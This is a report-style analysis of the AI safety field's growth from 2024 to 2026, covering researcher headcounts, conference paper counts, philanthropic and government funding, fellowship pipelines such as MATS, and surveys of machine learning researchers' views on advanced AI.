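Nobody appears to have published a new headcount of the field in 2026. If technical FTEs kept growing by 21 to 31 per cent a year, there were about 730 to 790 by September 2026, but these figures are extrapolated from the 2025 list and share all its omissions.

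### Counts of papers

The number of AI safety papers has grown much faster than the number of AI safety researchers. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted at ten conferences, based on their titles and abstracts. It defined safety fairly narrowly, as work to align, interpret or secure highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. This definition excluded general research on reliability and usually research on social bias.

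The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of all accepted papers. The conferences nearly tripled in size, so the 13-fold increase in share is a better measure of researchers' growing attention to the subject than the 38-fold increase in papers.

The definition also makes a large difference here. A first, deliberately inclusive pass found 3,172 safety papers over the six years. A second pass removed those in which safety was only a side issue, leaving 2,182. When Silva repeated the second pass with another language model, the two models gave the same result for 85 per cent of papers, but much of this overlap could have been due to chance because most papers passed.

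A much broader measure gives slower growth. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), found about 45,000 articles related to AI safety between 2018 and 2023. The annual number rose by 312 per cent, or about 33 per cent a year, and safety made up about 2 per cent of all AI research. ETO designed its classifier to include anything commonly linked to AI safety or security, so most of the articles' authors probably wouldn't appear on any list like McAleese's.

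ETO's newer data, for 2019 to 2024, support the complaint about missing Chinese groups. The number of articles with at least one author at a Chinese organisation rose by 365 per cent and reached a total of 6,772, while the number with an author at an American one rose by 66 per cent. These figures count only articles in English. Perhaps few of these authors work on severe risks, but a list with one Chinese group of 10 people could easily be missing others. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* describes changes to how it classifies research and identifies authors' employers, so the older and newer editions can't be joined into one series.

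Company researchers also publish a good deal of this work. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI from selected companies and universities between January 2020 and March 2025. It divided credit for each paper among the institutions involved, which gave companies 255 papers and universities 438. McAleese's list has 90 FTEs at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, or 15 per cent of the active total. The paper covers only some universities, so its counts aren't directly comparable with his, but the number of company papers somewhat supports readers who thought his company figures were low.

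Some of the largest groups on McAleese's list hardly affect the conference counts. Three organisations that mainly test models, the AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research, together accounted for 100 of the FTEs he counted. Silva found only 11 conference papers in six years whose main subject was evaluating dangerous capabilities. Such groups often publish reports on their own websites instead. Most conference papers on safety were about interpretability, attempts to break a model's safeguards, or training models to behave as intended.

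The 604 people on McAleese's list therefore probably wrote a minority of the 1,282 safety papers in 2025. Much of the growth in papers must have come from machine learning researchers who took up the subject without changing jobs. The sharpest rise, from 160 papers in 2023 to 580 in 2024, came largely from work done in the year or so after ChatGPT's release, when the main philanthropic funders were giving less than before.

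That timing counts against philanthropic grants as the main cause, but it doesn't show that these researchers had become worried about catastrophe. ChatGPT and its successors also gave them a new, widely used kind of system to study, and conference organisers were eager for papers about it. In Silva's sample, 37 per cent of safety paper abstracts didn't present their subject as a harm of any kind.

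## 2024 to 2026: funding commitments multiply

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it expected to commit over $1 billion by the end of the year. It had committed $352 million in August, about as much as in all of 2025.

August's unusually large total accounts for only part of the increase. If the 2026 total comes to exactly $1 billion, the other eleven months will average about $59 million, twice the monthly average for 2025.

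As late as March 2026, Coefficient Giving did not seem to expect this. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), published that month, chief executive Alexander Berger warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. Some teams planned to help start new organisations, which takes far more of a grantmaker's time per dollar than expanding existing ones.

Coefficient then started making grants faster and in larger amounts. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Jacob Tsimerman founded an institute to involve leading mathematicians in AI safety, and Coefficient approved $10 million for it 12 days after first discussing the idea with him. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant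 from Coefficient Giving*, the grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation.

The growth also looks more dramatic because it started from a low base. Berger acknowledged that the technical AI safety team had made a slow start in 2024. Its giving more than tripled, from $46 million that year to $157 million across more than 200 grants in 2025. If both sums are part of the larger totals, giving to security and field-building rose by a smaller 59 per cent, from $122 million to $194 million.

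### Other large funders

Manifund, an online grants platform, publishes the *AI safety funder bulletin*. These are its figures on 1 November 2026 for the six largest funders after Coefficient.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Planned or expected for 2026 | Total made public for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | None for AI safety |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | None |
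| Macroscopic | $30m | Up to $100m | None |
| Astralis Foundation | No yearly figure | About $100m | Over $60m raised or committed by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | $63m recommended |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | None |

The 2026 plans add up to about $759 million, six times the total of about $123 million that these funders had published for 2025. That total covers only Astralis and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), because the others had not published theirs.

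The largest entry, for the OpenAI Foundation, is also the least certain. The foundation is a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, and it describes AI resilience, its work on reducing AI's risks, as one of three initial priorities. In June it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for this work. The *AI safety funder bulletin* extrapolates from that figure to an estimate of $250 million for the year, but by November the foundation had not published a list of recipients.

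The OpenAI Foundation has given details of grants in other areas. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announces over $125 million for life-science datasets, and *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) names 163 non-profits that will share $50 million for community services, the arts and local journalism. AI resilience includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people, so technical AI safety research may receive much less than $250 million.

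The $200 million figure for Longview comes from a recruitment page that Longview has since removed. Longview now says only that it expects 2026 to be substantially bigger than 2025. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, plans to give up to $100 million across all its interests, which include animal welfare, AI misuse and cooperation between AI systems. Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors and mostly supports AI safety and governance in Europe and Asia.

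SFF's figure is much more certain. It recommended $63.1 million across 115 grants in its main 2026 round, more than twice the $14 million to $28 million it had expected. Jaan Tallinn is funding $34.1 million of that, almost the same as the $34.3 million SFF recommended in 2025. The growth comes from a second donor, Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's main backer, who is contributing $29 million.

Tallinn and Moskovitz also support Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka, a former manager of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), announced in July 2026. It lets donors share an application process and a group of evaluators. The funding Habryka first listed included $10 million from Tallinn, on condition that others matched it, and about $5 million from Moskovitz. The same two men therefore provide much of the money in seemingly separate funds.

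The LTFF shrank while the large funders grew. It made 100 to 200 grants a year until 2024, but only 20 in 2025, worth $1.2 million in total. It closed in August 2026, partly because of institutional difficulties in making grants to individuals, companies and policy projects. A smaller fund has replaced it.

In 2025, newcomers looking for small grants probably gained little from the rise in commitments. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, has since become a major source of small grants. By November 2026 it had made 1,276 of them, worth $9.15 million in total, almost all in 2026.

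### Government programmes and company contributions

Government programmes are smaller, and some of them also receive money from companies and charities. In July 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched an international research fund with over £15 million, described in *Announcing the Alignment Project*. The fund had grown to £27 million by the time UK AISI announced the first grants, chosen from more than 800 applications, in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

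The Canadian and Australian governments also support the fund, as do Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and several charities. OpenAI's £5.6 million is the largest contribution with a published amount. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces the same contribution as $7.5 million, so adding it to the Alignment Project's total would count it twice.

£27 million is about $36 million at the exchange rate those two figures imply, a tenth of what Coefficient committed in August 2026. If all of it went to the first 60 projects, they would receive an average of £450,000 each, but some of the money may be for later rounds.

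In the United States, the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the military's research agency, have set up AI Forge to fund university research on interpretability, AI control and resistance to attack. DARPA's *AI Forge* describes this as a national security programme, and one of the programme's aims is to help federal agencies adopt AI sooner. Much of the research could still reduce severe risks, but counting the whole programme as AI safety spending without qualification would be misleading.

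DARPA originally suggested budgets of $750,000 to $3 million or more for AI Forge projects lasting up to a year. *About AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, which runs the programme's online platform, gives a limit of $1.5 million per project for the first round and says new rounds should open about every six months. If each round funded five projects at that limit, AI Forge would pay out $15 million a year. By the time universities were asking questions about the first round, 129 institutions had joined, but no project had started.

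AI Forge may also have a modest effect on headcount. The lead researcher on each project must spend at least 20 per cent of their time on it. A professor who gives only the minimum adds 0.2 full-time equivalents, and any further increase depends on how many students and junior researchers the grant pays for.

In October 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA committed computing power, rather than cash, "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. That is $50 million a year by NVIDIA's own valuation. The computing power could make existing researchers more productive, but it won't fund salaries, and the bulletin's table doesn't include it.

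### Why the totals disagree

The figures in circulation for Coefficient's giving differ by more than a factor of two, even for completed years.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient's total for technical safety, security and field-building | $168m | $351m | Over $1bn expected |
| Coefficient's technical AI safety team | $46m | $157m | |
| McAleese's tally of public grants | $64m | | |
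| Two relevant funds in the public database | | $409m | $287m by mid-October |

Coefficient's total for 2024 is $104 million higher than the figure in McAleese's funding overview. Most of the difference is probably in security and field-building, because his figure already exceeds what the technical team says it gave. Some grants may also have entered the database after he last updated his overview in January 2025.

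Replacing his figure with Coefficient's would raise his 2024 total for all funders from $111 million to about $215 million. His figures for earlier years may also be too low, and Coefficient's new series can't correct them because it starts in 2024. The higher total therefore doesn't show that funding had recovered from FTX's collapse by then.

The database figure for 2025, by contrast, probably includes grants for AI policy and for work unrelated to AI, because it combines $324 million from a fund for AI with $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. It is also unstable, since the second fund's total for 2025 fell from $97 million to $85 million in two weeks that autumn, apparently because Coefficient had changed the dates or categories of some grants.

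The database is clearly incomplete for 2026. By mid-October it listed less for the year than Coefficient had committed in August alone. The *AI safety funder bulletin* identifies three missing grants: $160 million for Resolution, over $70 million for Redwood Research, and $10 million for Tsimerman's institute. Adding them brings the total to about $527 million, so known grants accounted for only about half of the expected $1 billion. Coefficient either had not published the rest or had not yet committed it.

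Comparing totals from different sources can therefore greatly exaggerate growth. The bulletin's full list comes to about $1.85 billion for 2026, nearly 17 times McAleese's total for 2024, while Coefficient's series rises sixfold over the same two years. New funders explain some of the difference, but the bulletin also defines AI safety more broadly and includes planned funding, and McAleese's total left out most of Coefficient's giving.

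Some entries in the bulletin's list overlap slightly because recipients regrant money they receive. In 2025, for example, Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot has its own row for the grants it makes.

### When grantees will spend the money

Coefficient's commitment to Redwood covers two years and averages about $35 million a year. Coefficient has also committed $68 million over three years, or about $22.7 million a year, to Epoch AI, which tracks and forecasts progress in AI. If both grants began on 1 October 2026 and the recipients spent them evenly, the amounts spent each year would be as follows.

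| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | $138m | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Spent | $14m | $58m | $49m | $17m |

Only about a tenth of the money would pay for work in 2026. Spending would peak in 2027, though these two grants add nothing to that year's commitments.

Coefficient described its new grant to Epoch as more than double its support over the previous four years, but the annual increase is larger. The earlier support must have averaged less than $8.5 million a year, and the new grant provides at least 2.7 times as much per year, roughly in line with Epoch's plan to triple its capacity.

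The period each figure covers also matters when comparing reports of Redwood's funding. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant. Five days later, Coefficient gave a figure of over $70 million for two years. The smaller sum could be one year's share of the larger, or a separate grant.

Resolution may not receive its full $160 million. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs. If hiring goes badly, the total for Coefficient's 2026 commitments will be too high by as much as $52 million. The hiring condition also means that the number of researchers can affect funding, just as funding affects the number of researchers.

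Recipients also need time to hire. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announced that FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, had raised the money during 2025 and planned to expand from 15 researchers to more than 30 over the following year. McAleese's September 2025 count was too early to include most of those hires or any effect of the 2026 commitments.

### Why Coefficient gave more

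In early 2025, Coefficient's technical team concluded that more capable AI systems had made safety experiments easier to do. The field had previously also lacked useful research approaches, but the team now thought progress depended mainly on money and people. It published a detailed call for proposals, which Coefficient credits with helping to more than triple technical giving that year.

Berger's views changed later. He had spent most of his time at Coefficient on global health and policy, and at first doubted that work on AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. In March 2026 he wrote that people who expected very capable AI soon had made much more accurate predictions than he had, which had struck him especially in the previous couple of months. He had half expected progress to slow each year, but it had not.

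By September, the head of Coefficient's AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking was giving shorter timelines to transformative AI as the first reason for moving faster, citing developments such as daily use of AI and the rise of systems that can program on their own. Coefficient still thinks most of what it funds would be worth doing even if transformative AI were further away.

The other main reason was the expected arrival of many new donors. Coefficient argues that because organisations take time to hire and plan, money is worth more to them now than it will be in two years.

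According to Stan, Berger told the news site Semafor that AI wealth would add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The projection covers all causes and depended on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public. If 1 per cent went to AI safety, that would be $400 million a year, more than Coefficient committed in 2025. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since gone public. Its employees and early investors can now turn shares into donations more easily, but nobody yet knows how much they will give or to what.

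### Belief, wealth and the order of events

The public record shows the order of events more clearly for this increase in funding than for earlier ones. Coefficient's technical team changed its assessment and then tripled its giving. A year later, Berger wrote that he and other leaders were taking short timelines more seriously, and the largest commitments followed. This order suggests that much of the new money came because funders changed their beliefs.

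This explanation fits 2026 better than 2025. Berger dated much of his change of mind to the winter of 2025 to 2026, after Coefficient's AI commitments had doubled. The technical team's reasons for expanding in 2025 were mostly about what research had become possible, rather than how soon the danger would arrive. New leadership may also have contributed, since the current head of AI safety grantmaking started around March 2025.

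Coefficient also had reason to stress urgency, because it was using both documents to recruit people and the September one to invite founders to apply for money. But it backed its explanation with several hundred million dollars, which makes the explanation more credible than a signature on an open letter.

Coefficient increased its giving to other causes at the same time, so worry about AI can't be the whole explanation. In July 2026, it gave $1 billion to GiveWell, which funds global health charities (*Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*). It had planned to give GiveWell $175 million that year. It also halved the minimum benefit per dollar that it requires from grants. Shorter AI timelines might explain why its biosecurity giving rose from $30 million in 2024 to over $150 million by September 2026, since AI could help someone develop a dangerous pathogen. They are a much weaker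 explanation for the GiveWell gift.

More money, or the expectation of it, would explain increases in every area. Berger wrote in March that Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Coefficient's giving, was eager to give faster, and that nearly every fund had a larger budget. The essay about GiveWell argues that Coefficient had the new AI wealth in mind, although Coefficient's announcement didn't mention that wealth. Rapid progress in AI may therefore have increased safety funding both by making funders more worried and by making them expect more money for every cause.

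These funding commitments don't show that researchers changed their minds about AI safety before the money arrived. If someone takes a new post at Redwood because of the salary, the grant attracted them, and the only beliefs that mattered were those of the Coefficient staff who decided to fund the post.

A fall in funding would also be hard to interpret because of the connection with AI companies. Chen, who works at Manifund, asked people familiar with AI safety funding how likely it was that the leading AI companies would lose around 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. One reported an AI model's estimate of 10 per cent and would have guessed higher, if anything. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both have a lot of money tied up in AI, so such a crash could reduce several of the field's main sources of funding at once. Unlike FTX's collapse, it would probably also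 persuade many people that transformative AI was further off.

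## 2025 and 2026: applicants, posts and the supply of senior researchers

MATS pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced researchers for about three months. It had 460 applicants for about 60 places in summer 2023. In 2026 it had 2,203 applicants and made 126 offers, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*

The table shows the cohorts for which the best figures are available. The numbers of fellows and mentors for summer 2023 come from Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023), and most of the later ones come from MATS's *Summer 2025* and *Summer 2026*. The 108 fellows for summer 2026 are those who accepted an offer, according to MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*. MATS had planned for 120.

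| Cohort | Applicants | Fellows | Mentors | Applicants per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 460 | 60 | 15 | 8 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 429 | 63 | 23 | 7 |
| Summer 2025 | About 2,300 | 98 | 57 | 23 |
| Summer 2026 | 2,203 | 108 | 100 | 20 |

MATS had an estimated 2,300 applicants for 98 places in summer 2025. The estimate is based on its acceptance rate that year, which was 4.3 per cent of the people who completed the first stage of an application.

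Applications to MATS rose fivefold between early 2024 and summer 2025. Most of the funding commitments of 2025 and 2026 came too late to explain that rise, because people had to apply for summer 2025 before June 2025. Applications then stayed level while commitments multiplied, although other programmes may have attracted some people who would otherwise have applied to MATS.

Part of the rise probably came from an easier application form. In winter 2023–24 most mentors set their own difficult questions and tasks, and MATS accepted that this would put off some promising people. By 2026 applicants began with a general form, which a language model screened. Some people also apply more than once. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the summer 2026 applicants said they had applied before. Excluding them leaves about 1,630 new applicants, 3.6 times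 the summer 2023 total.

The number of mentors grew faster than the number of fellows. There were four fellows for each mentor in summer 2023 and about one in summer 2026. Some fellows now join a research group with several mentors, so the supply of supervision may have grown less than the number of mentors did. MATS also turns away many people who offer to mentor. It took 57 of 115 prospective mentors for summer 2025 and 27 per cent for winter 2026.

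MATS therefore has enough volunteers, but it may lack mentors it considers good enough. It took only 77 fellows in winter 2024–25 because it could not add as many mentors and fellows as it had hoped.

A low acceptance rate doesn't mean that most rejected applicants were unsuitable. MATS found that information from applications explained at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. Scores on a coding test helped predict who got in, but not how well they did in the program. Mentors rated only accepted applicants, who had all done fairly well in the selection process, and this makes any link between applications and ratings harder to detect. Even so, some rejected applicants would probably have done as well as those MATS accepted.

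### What happens to fellows

Many research fellowships were even more selective, accepting fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, according to the April 2026 review of writing on hiring in the field. The review still projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete a fellowship that year.

Acceptance rates this low make the field look harder to enter than it is, because the same people apply to several programmes. If 1,000 people each apply to ten fellowships with 30 places each, every fellowship accepts 3 per cent of its applicants. But if nobody takes two places, 300 of the 1,000 people, or 30 per cent, get in somewhere.

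MATS reports that 80 per cent of the people who completed its programme before 2025 work in AI safety or security. If the same share held for every fellowship, the 2026 graduates would add at least 1,600 people to the field. McAleese's 2025 list had only about 600 technical FTEs, and at the growth rates his data support, it would gain perhaps 130 to 190 a year.

His list certainly misses some people, and some fellows attend two programmes or go into policy, but this can hardly explain a gap this large. Many fellows must be returning to their degrees, taking other jobs or still looking for a post.

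MATS probably has better results than most programmes. It is well known, full-time and mostly in person, whereas some fellowships are short, remote or part-time. According to MATS, about 75 per cent of its fellows continue into a paid extension of 6 to 12 months, which gives them more time to publish and look for work. The newest employment figure from MATS is slightly lower, with 75 per cent of everyone who finished before 2026 working in the field, perhaps only because recent graduates have had less time to find a job.

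The 80 per cent figure also doesn't show how much difference MATS made. In winter 2023–24, 37 per cent of fellows said that without MATS they would most likely have spent the period on independent alignment research, about a third of them with a mentor. In a survey of earlier fellows, 35 per cent said they would have taken part without pay. Fellows this committed might well have found a job in the field anyway.

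Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would give a better estimate. An independent audit of 17 training programmes in 2026 found that none had published such a comparison.

### Money, people or experienced leaders

In 2023 McAleese considered three possible limits on the field's growth: money, talented people and experienced leaders. He concluded that all three mattered, because each affected the others. More money would pay for training and higher salaries, which would bring in more talented people. Those people would produce credible research ideas, which would attract donors. Leaders would start organisations that could employ the newcomers.

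He suggested testing whether people or money were scarcer by asking whether the field would be better off with one more talented researcher or with that person's salary of, say, $100,000. If many good candidates were waiting for jobs, the money would be worth more, because an organisation could quickly hire one of them. If few were waiting, the money might go unspent.

McAleese thought MATS illustrated a shortage of leaders. It had rejected 400 applicants, so plenty of people were interested, and it cost less than $1 million, so he assumed it could get enough money. He concluded that the likely limit was the supply of mentors and of people able to run such a programme.

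He was probably wrong about the money. In the next cohort, MATS could not afford as many fellows as its mentors wanted. It cut the fellows' stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, which paid for about 18 more places. Mentors' time was also limited, and 95 per cent of mentors said that taking another fellow would slow their own projects. That winter's cohort supports McAleese's broader view that several shortages can exist at once.

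By late 2025, the emphasis in hiring had shifted towards senior staff. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, most of them focused on technical work. They described a shortage of people who could supervise others, even at organisations that had money. Because a senior researcher can guide only a few juniors well, organisations looked for people who needed little supervision. They preferred candidates who had already worked with someone they trusted, since a bad hire would take up time they didn't have.

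Fellowships help candidates get that kind of reference. When MATS asked 123 former fellows how the programme had helped them, 30 mentioned a stronger résumé, 24 professional contacts and 21 a reference from their mentor. Another 32 mentioned better research or technical skills. The survey was voluntary and drew mostly engaged and successful alumni.

A shortage of supervisors can limit a field's growth, however much money there is. For example, a hypothetical field with 20 senior researchers, who each supervise three juniors, employs 80 people. After three years, some juniors become senior and the rest leave.

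| Share of juniors who become senior | Seniors after 3 years | Juniors they can supervise | Total | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 35 | 105 | 140 | 21% |
| One half | 50 | 150 | 200 | 36% |

Money could speed this up only by keeping more juniors in the field, recruiting seniors from elsewhere, or helping each senior supervise more people. Research managers do the last of these by helping researchers plan their work and solve practical problems. The 2026 review lists research managers as particularly hard to find, although they don't need to be outstanding researchers.

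The measured benefit of research managers is modest. In winter 2023–24, the median MATS mentor said that a research manager had saved them four hours over the whole programme and helped them get 10 per cent more done. Four hours would not be enough for a mentor to take on another fellow.

The MATS interviews are limited as evidence because they record impressions rather than counts of vacancies, and because employers naturally prefer experienced staff who need no training. A few large organisations had enough supervisors but could not get internal approval for new posts. AI coding tools may also be reducing demand for juniors. Some interviewees said that experienced engineers got much more out of these tools than juniors did, because they could tell when the code was badly designed. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. If they are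 right, many junior applicants would still be without posts even if the field found plenty of supervisors.

### The shortage of grantmakers

A former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving estimated that only 30 to 60 people worldwide were making AI safety grants in early 2026. Longview had grown from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient's technical team had tripled.

Despite its shortage of staff time, Coefficient Giving committed far more money in 2026 than before, partly by making larger grants. Most of its grants of over $20 million for reducing global catastrophic risks date from 2026. A shortage of grantmakers therefore need not limit total funding. It is more likely to affect small or unfamiliar projects, which take a lot of work to assess per dollar granted.

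In September, Coefficient said it was hiring aggressively. But the *AI safety funder bulletin* noted that by 15 October Coefficient's careers page listed no open posts, though people could still send a general expression of interest. Coefficient may have just filled its vacancies, or it may mostly approach people directly. Either way, the number of advertised posts would be a poor measure of how badly it needs staff.

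### Posts, pay and grants for changing career

The same is true of other funders. On 1 November 2026, Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis advertised no posts. The OpenAI Foundation advertised 15, but the bulletin picked out only two as particularly relevant to AI safety. Funders employ few people, though, and no one seems to have counted research posts across the field.

When organisations do advertise, they often get plenty of applicants. Kidd wrote that MATS hires only about 2 per cent of the people who apply for its operations jobs. The 2026 review reports accounts of other general posts that attracted hundreds of applicants, very few of whom met the employer's requirements. Senior operations staff were especially scarce, because organisations wanted people with both long professional experience and a strong commitment to the field's aims.

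Employers can ease such a shortage by lowering their requirements, training people or paying more. Pay is hard to compare because few non-profits publish what their researchers earn. McAleese's pay estimates for the safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic ranged from $200,000 to $360,000, and company shares could add a good deal to that.

Some non-profits now offer similar salaries for technical staff. Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds, advertised two engineering posts in 2026 at $250,000 to $350,000 and a product manager post at $100,000 to $150,000. These are software jobs at one organisation, so their salaries aren't good evidence of what a typical safety researcher earns.

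Costs have risen more clearly at MATS. In summer 2026 each fellow received a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 computing budget. For winter 2027 MATS offers $19,200 and $24,000, which is 60 per cent more per fellow in total. Over 12 weeks of full-time work, the stipend rises from about $31 an hour to $40, the rate MATS paid in summer 2023.

MATS is also expanding. It started its first autumn cohort in September 2026 and plans to run three cohorts a year. If each cohort had 120 fellows and three quarters of them took an extension, the extensions alone would support 270 people a year. That would be 135 FTEs if the extensions lasted 6 months and 270 if they lasted 12, or between a fifth and almost half of McAleese's technical total for 2025. A headcount that included these fellows would rise almost automatically with MATS's funding, whether or not they later found permanent jobs.

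Other grants pay people to change careers. BlueDot Impact offers up to $200,000, and usually at least $20,000, to people moving into full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. The application takes about 45 minutes, and BlueDot decides in 12 days on average. In September 2026, Coefficient transferred its own career-change programme to BlueDot, along with money to support it. Halcyon Futures, which helps start new organisations, offers up to $500,000 and says it has supported 200 career transitions.

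These grants are among the most direct incentives to enter the field, but BlueDot has probably not paid for many full-time moves into AI safety yet. Its grants average only about $7,200, so most must have been for small projects, events or travel. Even if the whole $9.15 million had gone to career changes at $100,000 each, it would have paid for only about 90 people. Many of them would already have wanted to work on AI safety, and the grant would just have let them leave their jobs sooner.

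### What research money buys in other sciences

When funding for a science rises, employers can hire more researchers or pay the existing ones more. The balance depends on how readily new people enter the field. Economists measure this with the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which the number of researchers rises when pay rises by 1 per cent.

Suppose a field spends all its money on salaries. Spending equals the number of researchers times their pay. If the elasticity is *e* and spending grows by a factor of *G*, then:

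researchers grow by a factor of *G*^(*e*/(1+*e*))

pay grows by a factor of *G*^(1/(1+*e*))

The table shows what happens when spending doubles, for three invented elasticities.

| Elasticity | More researchers | Higher pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26% | 59% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 3 | 68% | 19% |

Austan Goolsbee's *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) compared US government spending on research and development with the wages of scientists and engineers in a large household survey. Wages rose significantly when spending did, particularly in fields close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of how much research the spending produced could be 30 to 50 per cent too high because they ignored the increase in pay.

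Goolsbee's result probably applies best to senior AI safety researchers. They take years to train, and AI companies compete for them, so extra money may largely raise their pay. The result applies less well to juniors. The field is tiny compared with machine learning as a whole, and MATS has 20 applicants for each fellow, so the field could hire many more juniors without raising pay if it had people to supervise them.

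Higher salaries can also increase the number of AI safety researchers, for example when a non-profit pays more to keep someone who would otherwise go to work on making AI more capable. In Goolsbee's terms, the supply of researchers to AI safety can therefore be more elastic than the supply of machine learning researchers in general.

A second risk is that funding grows quickly and then stops growing. The budget of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) doubled from about $14 billion in 1998 to about $27 billion in 2003 and then levelled off. In *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (2009), Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen found that the rapid rise and sudden slowdown had caused serious problems in the job market for biomedical researchers and had done little to improve young scientists' prospects. NIH funded about 30 per cent of applications for research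 project grants in 2003, but only about 20 per cent in 2006.

Their study describes a single episode and has no comparison group. University biomedicine also differs from AI safety, because its laboratories depend heavily on students and junior researchers on temporary contracts, whereas a safety researcher who loses a grant can often find work at an AI company. Fellows are more like the young biomedical scientists, because the 2,000 or more people completing fellowships in 2026 will need permanent posts later, when funding may no longer be growing so fast.

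Funders can also persuade established scientists to change subject, but it usually takes a lot of money. *The Elasticity of Science* (Kyle Myers, 2020) examined how the size of NIH grants for particular topics, and how close each topic was to a scientist's earlier work, affected who applied. Scientists needed substantial extra funding to make even a small change of direction. But NIH's calls for research on these topics seemed to attract more productive scientists, which may have more than made up for the extra cost.

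Moving into AI safety may cost less than changing subject in biology. A machine learning researcher who moves into interpretability can keep using the same models and much of the same code, while a biologist might need new equipment and years of new data. Myers also studied scientists with established research programmes, whereas many people who enter AI safety are students or engineers with less to give up. In winter 2023–24, MATS paid its fellows $30 an hour plus housing and food, and 21 per cent of them said they would otherwise most likely have been working at a technology company on something other than alignment.

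## What researchers say they believe and why they moved, 2016 to 2026

In autumn 2023 AI Impacts asked 1,329 machine learning researchers how much priority society should give AI safety research, and 70 per cent said it should get more. That is about 930 people, roughly three times the 300 technical safety researchers McAleese had counted worldwide a year earlier.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the result, which comes from a series of surveys that AI Impacts carried out in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. For each survey, AI Impacts invited people who had recently published at leading AI conferences. The series is the longest record of what machine learning researchers in general say about advanced AI. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the number of respondents in each survey. The December 2024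 results were published in September 2026, and this report takes them from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article about their publication on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio.

| Survey | Respondents | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence | Years away | Median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome | Median chance of extinction or disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
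| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 5% | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 | 5% | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 5% | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | – | 10% |

High-level machine intelligence means that machines working without help can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers, averages the curves and finds the year in which the average reaches 50 per cent. (It first published 2059 for the 2022 survey and later corrected this by a year.)

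The last two columns come from different questions. One is about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, with "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" as one of five outcomes. The other is directly about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The 10 per cent from 2024 is therefore not directly comparable with the 5 per cent from 2016.

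The dates depend heavily on wording. In 2023, respondents asked for the year matching a given probability put high-level machine intelligence about 17 years away, while those asked for the probability by a given year put it about 34 years away. When AI Impacts asked about the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks, the date was 2116. The dates are therefore poor forecasts, but changes between surveys are more informative because AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical. The date for occupations also moved earlier, from 2164 in 2022 to 2098 in 2024.

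### Timing, danger and support for research

Researchers' expectations about timing hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a separate 2019 survey that included 49 people who had also answered in 2016. Their combined date moved later, from 2062 to 2076, but the shift was not statistically significant. The combined date moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were 14 months apart. OpenAI released ChatGPT during those months.

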